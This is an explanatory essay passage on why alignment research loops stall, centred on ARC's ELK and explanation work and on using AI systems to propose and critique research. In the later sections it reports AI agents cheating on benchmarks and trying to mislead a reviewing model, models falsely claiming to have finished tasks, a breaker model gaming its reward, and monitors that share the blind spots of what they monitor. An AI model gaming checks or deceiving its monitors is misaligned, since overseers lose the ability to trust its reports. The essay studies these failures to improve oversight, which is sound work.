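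## Finding out why a loop has stalled

Researchers can't make a safety case until they have a method to defend, and they may get stuck before then. The loop has stalled when further rounds no longer change what they believe about the problem. Many proposals can fail in a row without a stall if each counterexample exposes a premise the researchers hadn't noticed.

They can check by writing down beforehand how they expect each round to end. Suppose a breaker is 95% sure that a counterexample already on the list will defeat the next proposal, and that breakers who say this are right about 95% of the time. On average, the result then provides

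$$-\big(0.95\log_2 0.95 + 0.05\log_2 0.05\big) \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

of information, against a full bit for a round that could equally well go either way. A rare surprise may still matter a great deal, so a low figure isn't a reason to stop. But players who can nearly always predict the result should find out why before they play many more rounds.

A stalled loop can take three forms:

- Every new proposal falls to an old counterexample.
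- Nobody has a new proposal.
- Nobody can break a particular proposal, yet nobody trusts it.

Each form has several possible causes, and the wrong remedy can waste years. Recruiting fifty more builders won't help if the task is impossible, and a group that has only run out of its own ideas shouldn't spend its time trying to prove the task impossible.

### Christiano's next steps

In 2021, Christiano described what he does in each state of play. He was explaining how he works, but most of his steps also test for a possible cause of a stall.

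| State of play | What Christiano does | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| He has no failure story for a class of algorithms | Tries to tell one that defeats the whole class | The algorithms share a weakness |
| He still has no failure story | Fills in the details of the algorithm | The proposal was too vague to attack |
| The algorithm is precise and still unbroken | Implements it | The argument on paper missed something |
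| Every current algorithm looks doomed | Designs a new one around the known failure stories | Some of the old counterexamples no longer apply |
| Every algorithm looks doomed and he has no new idea | Adds detail to the stories until they hold up or contradict something known | The stories were too permissive |
| He has many separate stories and no new idea | Tries to merge them into one story about why alignment might be impossible | The task may be impossible |

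The list has no step for a group whose members all think alike, or for a badly posed problem. Christiano did recognize the second danger, calling the problem statement "incredibly imprecise" because it leaves open which stories are plausible and what an algorithm may assume about the world. But he thought there was a precise problem underneath, which researchers were trying to find.

### Impossible, or only unsolved

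Christiano counts a good explanation of why alignment is impossible as a second "victory condition". He thinks that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. Even for the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, researchers have produced results about why it is so hard to settle. In alignment, a convincing hard case would also show what a working method has to assume about the world.

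To look for one, researchers can try to merge their failure stories. Let $F(M, w)$ mean that method $M$ fails in world $w$. A long run of counterexamples suggests, without proving it, that every method fails somewhere:

$$\forall M\ \exists w\ F(M, w)$$

If that is true, no method meets the worst-case standard. A single hard case would establish something stronger:

$$\exists w\ \forall M\ F(M, w)$$

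Here, developers would be stuck even if they knew which world they were in. The difference affects what the builder can propose next. Suppose a penalty on slow reporters works in world A but not in world B, while a penalty on complicated reporters works in B but not in A. If an easy experiment can tell A from B, the builder can now propose running it and then choosing the penalty. The experiment wouldn't help in a third world that had both difficulties at once.

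ARC merged nine difficulties this way in its contest list. But even if every proposal so far fails in a merged story, the next one may not, so the story still needs an argument that covers methods nobody has thought of.

Another test is to give the builder whatever is missing in the problem as stated. In ELK, developers lack correct labels for the hard cases. If gradient descent couldn't learn the direct translator even from correct labels, a better source of labels wouldn't help. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center thought this was probably true of some cases where its own approach failed, and that these were therefore good candidates for cases where no approach would work.

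### Loose stories and loose proposals

If old counterexamples defeat every proposal, the breaker's stories may be too permissive. The remedy is to add detail to the stories, as Christiano did with his story about a model made of atoms. For a story about a network that reasons by logical deduction, he can specify the formal language, the order in which the network searches for proofs, and why this leads to misalignment in a toy scenario.

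Christiano responds to the objection that real networks are messier than this by saying he hasn't seen an alignment scheme that works *because* a network is complicated. A bigger and messier network is more likely to have *some* part with a given good property, such as a neuron that people can easily understand, but less likely to have that property in *every* part. This is a good answer to a builder whose method needs every part to behave well, but a weaker one if the method needs only one reliable part.

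When added detail exposes a contradiction, researchers should state the assumption that excludes the story, so that later builders know they are relying on it. They can also test the story by applying its reasoning to a method that everyone agrees works. If the same reasoning would show that networks can't learn to recognise handwritten digits, for example, it is flawed.

If people distrust a proposal that nobody can break, it may be too vague, in which case the builder should make it more precise. If it is already precise and people still distrust it, they should say what they doubt. They may have an argument they haven't put into words, or they may think the breakers weren't good enough to find a flaw.

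### Shared ideas and badly posed problems

When nobody has a new proposal, there may be none to find, or everyone may be drawing on the same few ideas. Comparing outsiders' ideas with insiders' can help show which is true. ARC's contest brought in outsiders, and many of them converged on similar strategies, but they had all started from the same report. A cleaner test would give half the newcomers only the problem statement and the other half the full history of proposals and counterexamples. If the first group's ideas were much more varied, the history would be narrowing people's thinking.

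But the outsiders have to understand the work. David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, volunteered to write public explanations of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he recalls that he kept postponing this because he could never present the plans to the satisfaction of Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood them best. If a colleague couldn't explain the plans well enough after a year, outsiders' failure to improve on them is weak evidence of how good the plans are.

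Outsiders can also revise their first impressions. A vocal critic of ARC's agenda wrote *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* after a work trial of about three months at ARC, and describes the post as a "nuanced 'I was wrong' post".

A badly posed problem is harder to detect, since the only real test is to restate it and see whether the new version is easier to work on. AI debate got past the obfuscated arguments problem partly because its designers changed what the honest debater had to do. A restatement is promising if it lets researchers solve special cases, measure how close they are to a solution, or turn an old counterexample into a stated condition. They then have to check that solving the new problem would still help with the original.

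### ARC's forecasts for 2022

ARC is a good test case because it made forecasts and later explained some of its changes of direction. At the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues saw many unexplored approaches to ELK and didn't see "much reason to believe we are stuck". They were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard.

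Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of *major* progress within a year at 25%. Earlier in 2021, he had given 25–50% for the broader goal of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story. He said this estimate came from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", including that the problem had seemed much harder to him ten years before.

On these numbers, a year without major progress was the likeliest outcome, so it would say little about whether ELK could be solved. For illustration, suppose the chance of major progress was 35% if a solution existed and 15% if it didn't, which averages to Christiano's 25%. A year without it would lower the probability that a solution exists from 50% to

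$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.65}{0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.5 \times 0.85} \approx 43\%$$

### Looking for the normal reason

In November 2022, ARC reported that over the past year it had shifted to working almost entirely on mechanistic anomaly detection, which the ELK report had named as its top candidate. The plan was to check whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. ARC wanted to explain the diamond's normal appearance on camera in terms of the predictor's weights and inputs.

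Perhaps the video keeps showing a diamond because light keeps reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but that explanation no longer applies because the atoms moved. It wouldn't apply even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, and the swap was a very large disturbance.

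In the simplest version, the diamond can appear safe for $N$ separate reasons, which occur in the training data with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$. The developers don't know which reasons involve tampering, but they have chosen the data carefully enough to believe that the bad ones make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the total. They consider every set $S$ of reasons that covers the rest:

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\geq\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

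Any such set might be the complete list of good reasons, so the developers treat a new case as possible tampering if it depends on a reason that at least one of these sets leaves out. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, a new case raises an alarm if it depends on a reason behind 0.5% of the training cases, but not if it depends on one behind 30%.

The Alignment Research Center itself looked for flaws in this proposal and found two kinds of false alarm. In one, $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and a billion equally common mechanisms keep objects in place, so each mechanism is rare enough to look like tampering. ARC thought it could handle this problem.

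The other problem was more serious. If the training data contain no robberies and the AI later stops a robber, the diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in training, so the defence looks as suspicious as a fake diamond. ARC hoped to tell the two apart with a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the diamond is still there and affects both the camera and the plate in the usual way, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor. ARC put the idea aside until it knew more about what an explanation was.

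The new approach did allow a version of the builder-breaker game with a clear winner. A defender commits to a detection algorithm, and an attacker then trains a backdoor into a network, so that certain inputs trigger unusual behaviour. The defender has to recognise those inputs when they arrive. The players can count how many attacks the defender catches, so they don't need to agree on whether a failure story is plausible.

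### What counts as an explanation

By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was devoting about a third of its research to defining "explanation". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* covers a problem that ARC called open and central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Mathematicians already presume independence informally, and ARC wanted a formal version of this practice.

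Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, are prime numbers that differ by 2. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs, but a simple argument persuades most mathematicians. A number near $x$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln x$. If the primality of $n$ and $n+2$ were independent, the number of pairs below a million would be about

$$\int_2^{10^6} \frac{dx}{(\ln x)^2} \approx 6{,}250$$

Whether $n$ is prime and whether $n+2$ is prime aren't independent, because if $n$ is odd, then so is $n+2$. Correcting for this and for similar connections involving 3, 5 and the other primes multiplies the estimate by about 1.32, giving about 8,250. The true count is 8,169. In this kind of argument, we assume independence until someone points out a connection, then adjust the estimate. This proves nothing, but it explains why twin primes are about as common as they are.

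ARC's plan depends on the no-coincidence principle, a bold belief that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation of this kind, and that in the right formal language the explanation isn't much longer than the statement. ARC proposed a computational version in 2025. A network's behaviour is a mathematical fact, so if the principle holds, the behaviour should have an explanation that an algorithm might find while the network trains.

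Matolcsi thinks the principle is dubious but could be true. The possible counterexample that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns grids of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture, but he and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to hold that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation that nobody has found. This position is uncomfortably close to a builder's promise that someone will work out the details later.

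### Questions left for later

Matolcsi was more worried about facts that have no explanation inside the network. When someone types "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and a lot of history, so an explanation of the model's behavior has to include this as a brute fact about the training data. But if the explanation can also include "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it is useless for detecting deception. ARC couldn't say which brute facts an explanation should be allowed to include.

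It also had no method for stopping an explanation-finder from explaining too much. For example, a network might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search rewarded for connecting the two facts might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that plans to deceive people.

Matolcsi noticed that his colleagues often put off their hardest questions until they had solved this problem of empirical regularities, but they weren't working on it because they had no good way to start. He suspected the project would fail at this problem. By his account, ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. He gave them roughly zero, though he admits that with so much at stake, he would have been obliged to keep working at ARC if his estimate had been any higher.

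This looks like the stall in which nobody can break a proposal and nobody trusts it. Matolcsi didn't claim to have a counterexample. He worried that parts of the plan might be theoretically impossible, but most of his concerns were that it was enormously ambitious and that ARC had built almost none of it. Because "explanation" was undefined, a breaker had little to attack. In his own list, Christiano recommends filling in the details in this situation, and ARC did something close to that next.

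### A standard that a method can fail

For a time, the Alignment Research Center described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which takes networks apart to see how they work, with formal verification, which proves that programs behave as intended. In 2025 it chose a narrower goal, which one of its researchers describes in *Competing with sampling* (2025) as predicting a network's outputs better than anyone could by running it on random inputs.

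The practical motive is to train AI systems not to do things that are catastrophic but very rare. Imagine a detector that signals a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who understands the network well enough to know that the conditions are independent can multiply the three probabilities to get $10^{-18}$. Estimating the probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while catching the catastrophe itself by random sampling would take about $10^{18}$.

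No method can do this well on every network, because some have no structure to exploit. ARC therefore asks only that its method never do worse than sampling. Averaging a network's output $M_\theta(x)$ over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The matching sampling principle holds that for every setting $\theta$ of the network's parameters there is a short explanation $\pi$ that lets an estimator $G$ do as well in about the same time:

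$$\Big(G(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\Big)^2 \;\leq\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

$G$ must also work from the network's structure rather than generalise from examples. Suppose an explanation suggests that the average output is 0, and $G$ then evaluates 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but $G$ must return $100/2^n$, because those 100 outputs don't change the estimate for the remaining inputs. ARC has no formal definition of this requirement, but its researchers have firm enough opinions about what satisfies it to guide their work.

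*Competing with sampling* points out a loophole in this first version of the principle. The explanation could state the average output, and $G$ could copy it. ARC's repair gives the network a second input, $c$, and requires accurate estimates on average over random values of $c$. A single number is no longer enough, because $G$ has to estimate a separate average for each value of $c$. The change looks more like a discovery than a patch, because ARC added a requirement that real understanding ought to meet instead of banning explanations that contain the answer.

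By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a method that matched sampling on a geometry problem about random half-spaces. For networks with random weights, it had a method that worked in experiments and a sketch of a proof. It had also made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. None of this was ready for publication. In 2026, ARC described more general methods and launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. Contestants can test their methods against sampling, so this contest should need fewer judgement calls than the one for ELK.

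### The reason ARC gave

In 2022, ARC said it was concentrating on explanations because an honest reporter seemed "deeply connected to the reasons for certain regularities" in the training data. ARC didn't say that every other approach to ELK was hopeless, or that it had run out of ideas.

The 2025 account is more useful for diagnosing a stall. Its author saw faster progress that year than at any time since first interning at ARC in 2022, and credits most of it to the new goal, which was more concrete and closer to a useful application. Before that, ARC had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress" or to decide when a method was good enough.

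That supports the view that ARC had posed its problem badly, in that nobody could tell how close a partial answer came. Part of the trouble was vagueness, since ARC was looking for explanations without an agreed standard for them. The evidence is limited because it comes from a researcher who was enthusiastic about the new direction, in a post also meant to recruit staff, and ARC's results were still unpublished.

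ARC's statements give less support to the other causes. The matching sampling principle covers every possible setting of a network's parameters, so ARC has kept a demanding standard and hasn't decided that its failure stories were too permissive. It hasn't blamed a shared stock of ideas either, although Matolcsi's trouble explaining the plans suggests that outsiders had little chance to contribute.

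The task may be impossible, which would explain the stall, though ARC didn't give this as a reason for changing direction. In 2022 ARC saw a good chance that finding explanations would prove impossible "via this plan or any other". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the current plan into two bets. He thinks the first, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

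Restating a problem can also speed up progress by dropping the hard part. Matolcsi worried about this when ARC turned to small networks that do tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, where brute facts about the world never arise. An ARC researcher who replied to him at first hoped to avoid those facts for the time being, but after more thought agreed that no realistic application could avoid them. The researcher still expected them to be easier to study once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

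In 2026, someone who had recently returned to ARC gave Matolcsi a bolder answer. ARC no longer treats any fact about a pure computation as brute. It expects to find an explanation for all of a network's learned structure that is about as large as the network, and to leave unstructured details to the estimator, which captures more of them with more computing time. Only facts about the outside world, such as "Obama" following "Barack", need separate treatment, and ARC wants those to be as simple as possible. "The model always behaves nicely" would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

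This moves the difficulty to an earlier step and makes failure easier to recognise. If ARC can't explain a network that works entirely inside a well-defined computer environment, it can no longer blame the messiness of the world. ARC has postponed testing the separation of the two kinds of fact until it can explain purely computational systems. So Matolcsi's complaint about postponed questions still applies, though the postponed question is now smaller.

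Christiano thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months of his return in August 2026. In the comments on his announcement, someone replying for ARC acknowledges that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, its collection of very small trained models, would be a huge milestone. ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

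## When AI systems propose and attack

A loop that has stalled because people ran out of ideas or time might start again if AI systems wrote some of the proposals and looked for some of the flaws. AI attempts at open research problems are already cheap. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's models attempt open conjectures from recent mathematics papers, and a typical attempt cost between about $0.40 and $1.70. If each proposal and each attack cost a dollar, a thousand proposals with ten attacks on each would cost about $11,000, a small fraction of what ARC paid out in ELK prizes.

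How much anyone would learn from those attempts depends on how good the models are at finding flaws and on whether the models writing the proposals have learned which flaws the reviewers miss.

### Solving a problem and refuting a wrong answer

The first careful measurement with language models, *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggested that breaking is harder than building, even though the breaker needs only one bad case. The paper introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 items drawn from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Each item pairs a problem with a subtly wrong program that a contestant submitted. The model must write code that prints a legal input on which the program fails. A computer then runs the wrong program and a correct one on that input and compares the outputs, so nobody has to judge whether the counterexample is plausible.

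The researchers favoured programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them, and discarded those that random inputs could break within a minute. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model they tested, broke about 9% of the remaining programs. Its contest rating suggested it could solve about 48% of the same problems.

That gap is partly a product of the study's design. Sinha and colleagues estimated the 48% from ratings instead of having the model solve the problems, and they had chosen wrong programs that were hard to break. The design less easily explains why showing o3-mini a correct solution barely raised its success rate at breaking wrong programs, from 8.6% to 9.3%. Neither a problem's difficulty nor the skill of the program's author predicted which programs the models would break.

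By 2026 models had become much better at finding inputs that break flawed programs. In tests reported in *CodeHacker* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 broke about 65% of them, but only 24% with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected another set of flawed programs from a Chinese contest site. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave these to Claude Opus 4.8, which had one try at each and no tools. It broke 77% of the programs that ordinary tests catch, and 67% of those that had passed the ordinary tests until a user found a failing input. The two best models of early 2025 had broken only about 4% of the programs of this second kind in REFUTE. The programs differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain most of a rise that large.

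These rates don't show whether breaking is now easier than solving. The conjectures allow a more direct comparison, because a model could try to prove or refute each one. Jenne and colleagues gave 200 of them, chosen at random, to GPT-5.6 Sol, then passed the unresolved ones and the earlier attempts to two stronger models in turn. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. No mathematician has checked these results, but fresh copies of the same models reviewed them and accepted 84%.

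Refutations seem to have outnumbered proofs because some conjectures were easy to refute. In the first two rounds, the reviewing models classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples as ones a specialist would have on a standard list, and the rest as standard constructions. Some worked only because the conjecture was loosely worded. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point, which the model itself labelled a "literal counterexample". In the third round, on conjectures that both earlier attempts had failed to resolve, the models proposed 11 proofs and only 6 counterexamples, five of which needed a less obvious construction.

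An AI breaker working on alignment proposals would probably produce many literal counterexamples too. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem in mind when they excluded borderline cases and the "banana" reporter. A builder can answer most literal counterexamples by changing a few words, so many rounds of them would teach researchers very little. It would be more useful to reword the proposal, send it back, and count only the counterexamples that still work.

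Failed attempts can mislead people too. The models' unresolved answers typically contained five to eight statements with proofs and read as if a solution were close, but neither their length nor the number of results in them predicted success in the next round. In one later attempt, a model reported that the central inequality in an earlier attempt was false.

### A breaker that stops looking

Developers can train a model to be a better breaker, but the obvious reward, for judging correctly whether a program is right, works badly on its own. Deng and colleagues trained a model called Arbiter on 20,000 programs, of which 85% were wrong. In one trial run they used only this reward, and the model soon almost stopped testing. Its tool use fell from 4.9 times per program to less than one, while its reward rose because "wrong" was usually the correct answer. Its accuracy on a separate set of programs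 stayed between 56% and 58%.

Most ELK proposals have failed, so a breaker who predicted failure every time would usually be right but would be no use. Deng and colleagues addressed this problem in a model that judges programs, much as the builder-breaker game does, by asking for a specific case of failure. The model earned 0.05 points for correctly rejecting a program without evidence and 0.75 for finding an input that broke it. This training raised the share of wrong programs it broke from 41% to 63%.

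The model couldn't provide similar evidence when it accepted a program, because no single input shows that a program is correct. It earned the full reward for a correct acceptance, so it could still gain by guessing.

In the same experiments, one attempt by Arbiter succeeded more often than eight attempts by the original model without tools, on every set of programs. Repeated attempts helped, but copies of one model have the same training and tend to miss the same things, as human breakers with a shared background do. When Jenne and colleagues' reviewing models accepted 84% of the proposed results, they may have been repeating the mistakes of the models that wrote those results.

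### Proposals that have learned to pass

Passing a review is like surviving one attempt to break a proposal, so Bayes' theorem applies in the same way. The table shows the results for 1,000 proposals, 950 of them flawed, assuming every sound one passes. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for alignment proposals.

| Review | Flawed proposals that pass | Sound proposals that pass | Share of passing proposals that are flawed |
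|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer catches 90% of flaws | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| A second, independent reviewer catches 90% of what is left | about 10 | 50 | 16% |
| The second reviewer is a copy that misses the same flaws | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| The proposer has learned to satisfy the reviewer, who now catches 30% | 665 | 50 | 93% |

In the last row, passing review lowers the chance of a flaw only from 95% to 93%, even though the reviewer is no less careful than before and may have an excellent record on proposals written by people.

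A catch rate near 90% is realistic for contest programs. In one of Deng and colleagues' tests, none of the programs had been written to fool the model, and two-thirds were wrong. The paper's figures imply that the model rejected 89% of the wrong programs and accepted 77% of the correct ones, so about 22% of the programs it accepted were wrong. At the same rates, about 73% of the accepted programs would have been wrong if 95% of all the programs had been.

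A proposer can learn to satisfy a reviewer without meaning to deceive anyone. Training a model on reviewers' approval rewards a flawed proposal that passes as much as a sound one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the remaining errors will therefore mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and three of the four also worked on the safety case built around AI debate. They think the plan to automate alignment research could fail even if no AI system deliberately sabotages it.

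They expect some of the errors to be unlike human ones. An AI agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could see from the name that it is being tested. A person would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check for it.

Developers have reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. This matters for ELK because a worst-case solution may not exist. A researcher who asks a model for one may be setting an impossible task, and should expect some answers that only look like solutions.

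Picking the best of many proposals also puts pressure on the reviewer. Let $g$ be a proposal's true quality and $s$ the reviewer's score, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with correlation $\rho$. If the two are linearly related, a proposal with score $s$ has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The expected quality of the highest-scoring proposal out of $N$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } N \text{ scores}]$$

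The highest of 4,096 normally distributed scores is, on average, about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect reviewer would therefore find a proposal that much better than average, and a reviewer with $\rho = 0.5$ would find one 1.8 standard deviations better. A simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives almost exactly this result.

In this simple model, choosing from more proposals always helps a little. But it can do harm once a proposer finds features that raise the score without raising quality. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who optimised a model against a fixed, learned judge. The judge's scores kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* claims that only formal checks, such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games, stay reliable when systems are optimised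 strongly enough against them.

Researchers can protect themselves somewhat by keeping a few reviewers away from the proposer, so that it never learns what satisfies them. They can also measure the rate at which reviewers catch errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The hidden errors should come from the kind of model whose proposals are under review, because a catch rate measured on human mistakes may be far too high.

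Even sound papers can together lead to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, and that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Copies of one model could produce such a set in an afternoon, and if the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

### Work that people can judge only by thinking

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. Some research has a clear number to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. Most empirical science has no single number, but researchers can run further experiments and check each other's mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they never get a result that shows whether they were right.

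Carlsmith puts much alignment research in that last group, including developing and criticising methods that nobody can test yet, which is a fair description of the builder-breaker game. He thinks people have a weak record of judging such work, because they keep disagreeing about it for so long.

An obvious reply is that if human researchers could eventually solve alignment without AI, they must be able to recognise a good solution, so they should be able to recognise an equally good one from a machine. Carlsmith answers that people don't judge their colleagues' work only by reading it. They often also have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the answer right. They may have much less evidence that an AI system is trying to do so, and would then have to rely on the work itself. This answer is strong if the system has been optimised for approval, because its work would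 be persuasive whether or not it was right.

He still sees some hope for automation, because current models already seem to him decent at philosophy and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments to finish. He would automate empirical research first. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on methods for checking AI work, and people could use the best methods to check the conceptual work. He admits that these experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where nobody has a set of correct answers to compare against. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about applying these methods to conceptual work. If people can't tell whether conceptual work is right, they also can't measure whether a checking method that works elsewhere still works there.

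Carlsmith's division also shows how far the results on programs and conjectures apply. Claude Opus 4.8 could break 67% of the harder programs because a computer could check each attempt by running the program. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trained models to write counterexamples that a proof checker can verify, and tested them on 1,058 textbook problems. Neither method can check a failure story about a future AI system, so people would still have to decide whether it was plausible.

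### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study associated with Anthropic, tested AI agents as researchers on problems where success is measurable. It used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared their scores.

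For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks together. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{baseline}}$$

They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero, although its ordinary average was 53%. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

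For each failure, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Each person also had at most eight hours and never saw a score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that agents can supply promising methods on a scale that people can't match.

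Some of the agents tried to get past the checks. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. One agent planned to "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of the imitations or disguised plans reached the top three for its failure. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed whatever that model tends to miss, and 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

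The agents also proposed similar methods. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers. In two extra runs, an AI judge accepted only ideas it considered novel. The winning ideas became more original than the human ones, and in the simulated conversations the new method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery. Requiring novelty seems easy to try when a loop stops producing new ideas, though it doesn't reliably produce better ones.

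Chen and colleagues contrast their ten problems with ELK, which they class as hard to supervise. In ELK's SmartVault example, an agent could try thousands of training methods, but a score based on human labels would never separate the human simulator from the direct translator. Their paper has a narrower title than the version on Anthropic's blog, which is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

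Agents did just as well when they chose their own starting ideas as when they began from a human researcher's. But they still depended on conceptual work by the researchers, who had already decided which ten failures mattered, what counted as an instance of each, and which benchmarks measured it. Most of what is missing for ELK is this kind of conceptual work.

Even when a score exists, someone has to argue that it measures safety. After security incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests, including a security exercise with no legitimate solution.

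The study gives more support to Carlsmith's first step than to his second. Agents can probably do much of the experimental work on alignment, including experiments on how well reviewers catch planted flaws. They could also work on ARC's estimation challenge, where anyone can compare a method with sampling. Nobody has shown that a model can reliably tell a good ELK proposal from a merely persuasive one. ARC's contest entries would make a poor test of that, because ARC published its counterexamples in 2022 and a model may remember them. The test would need new proposals with flaws that nobody has written about.
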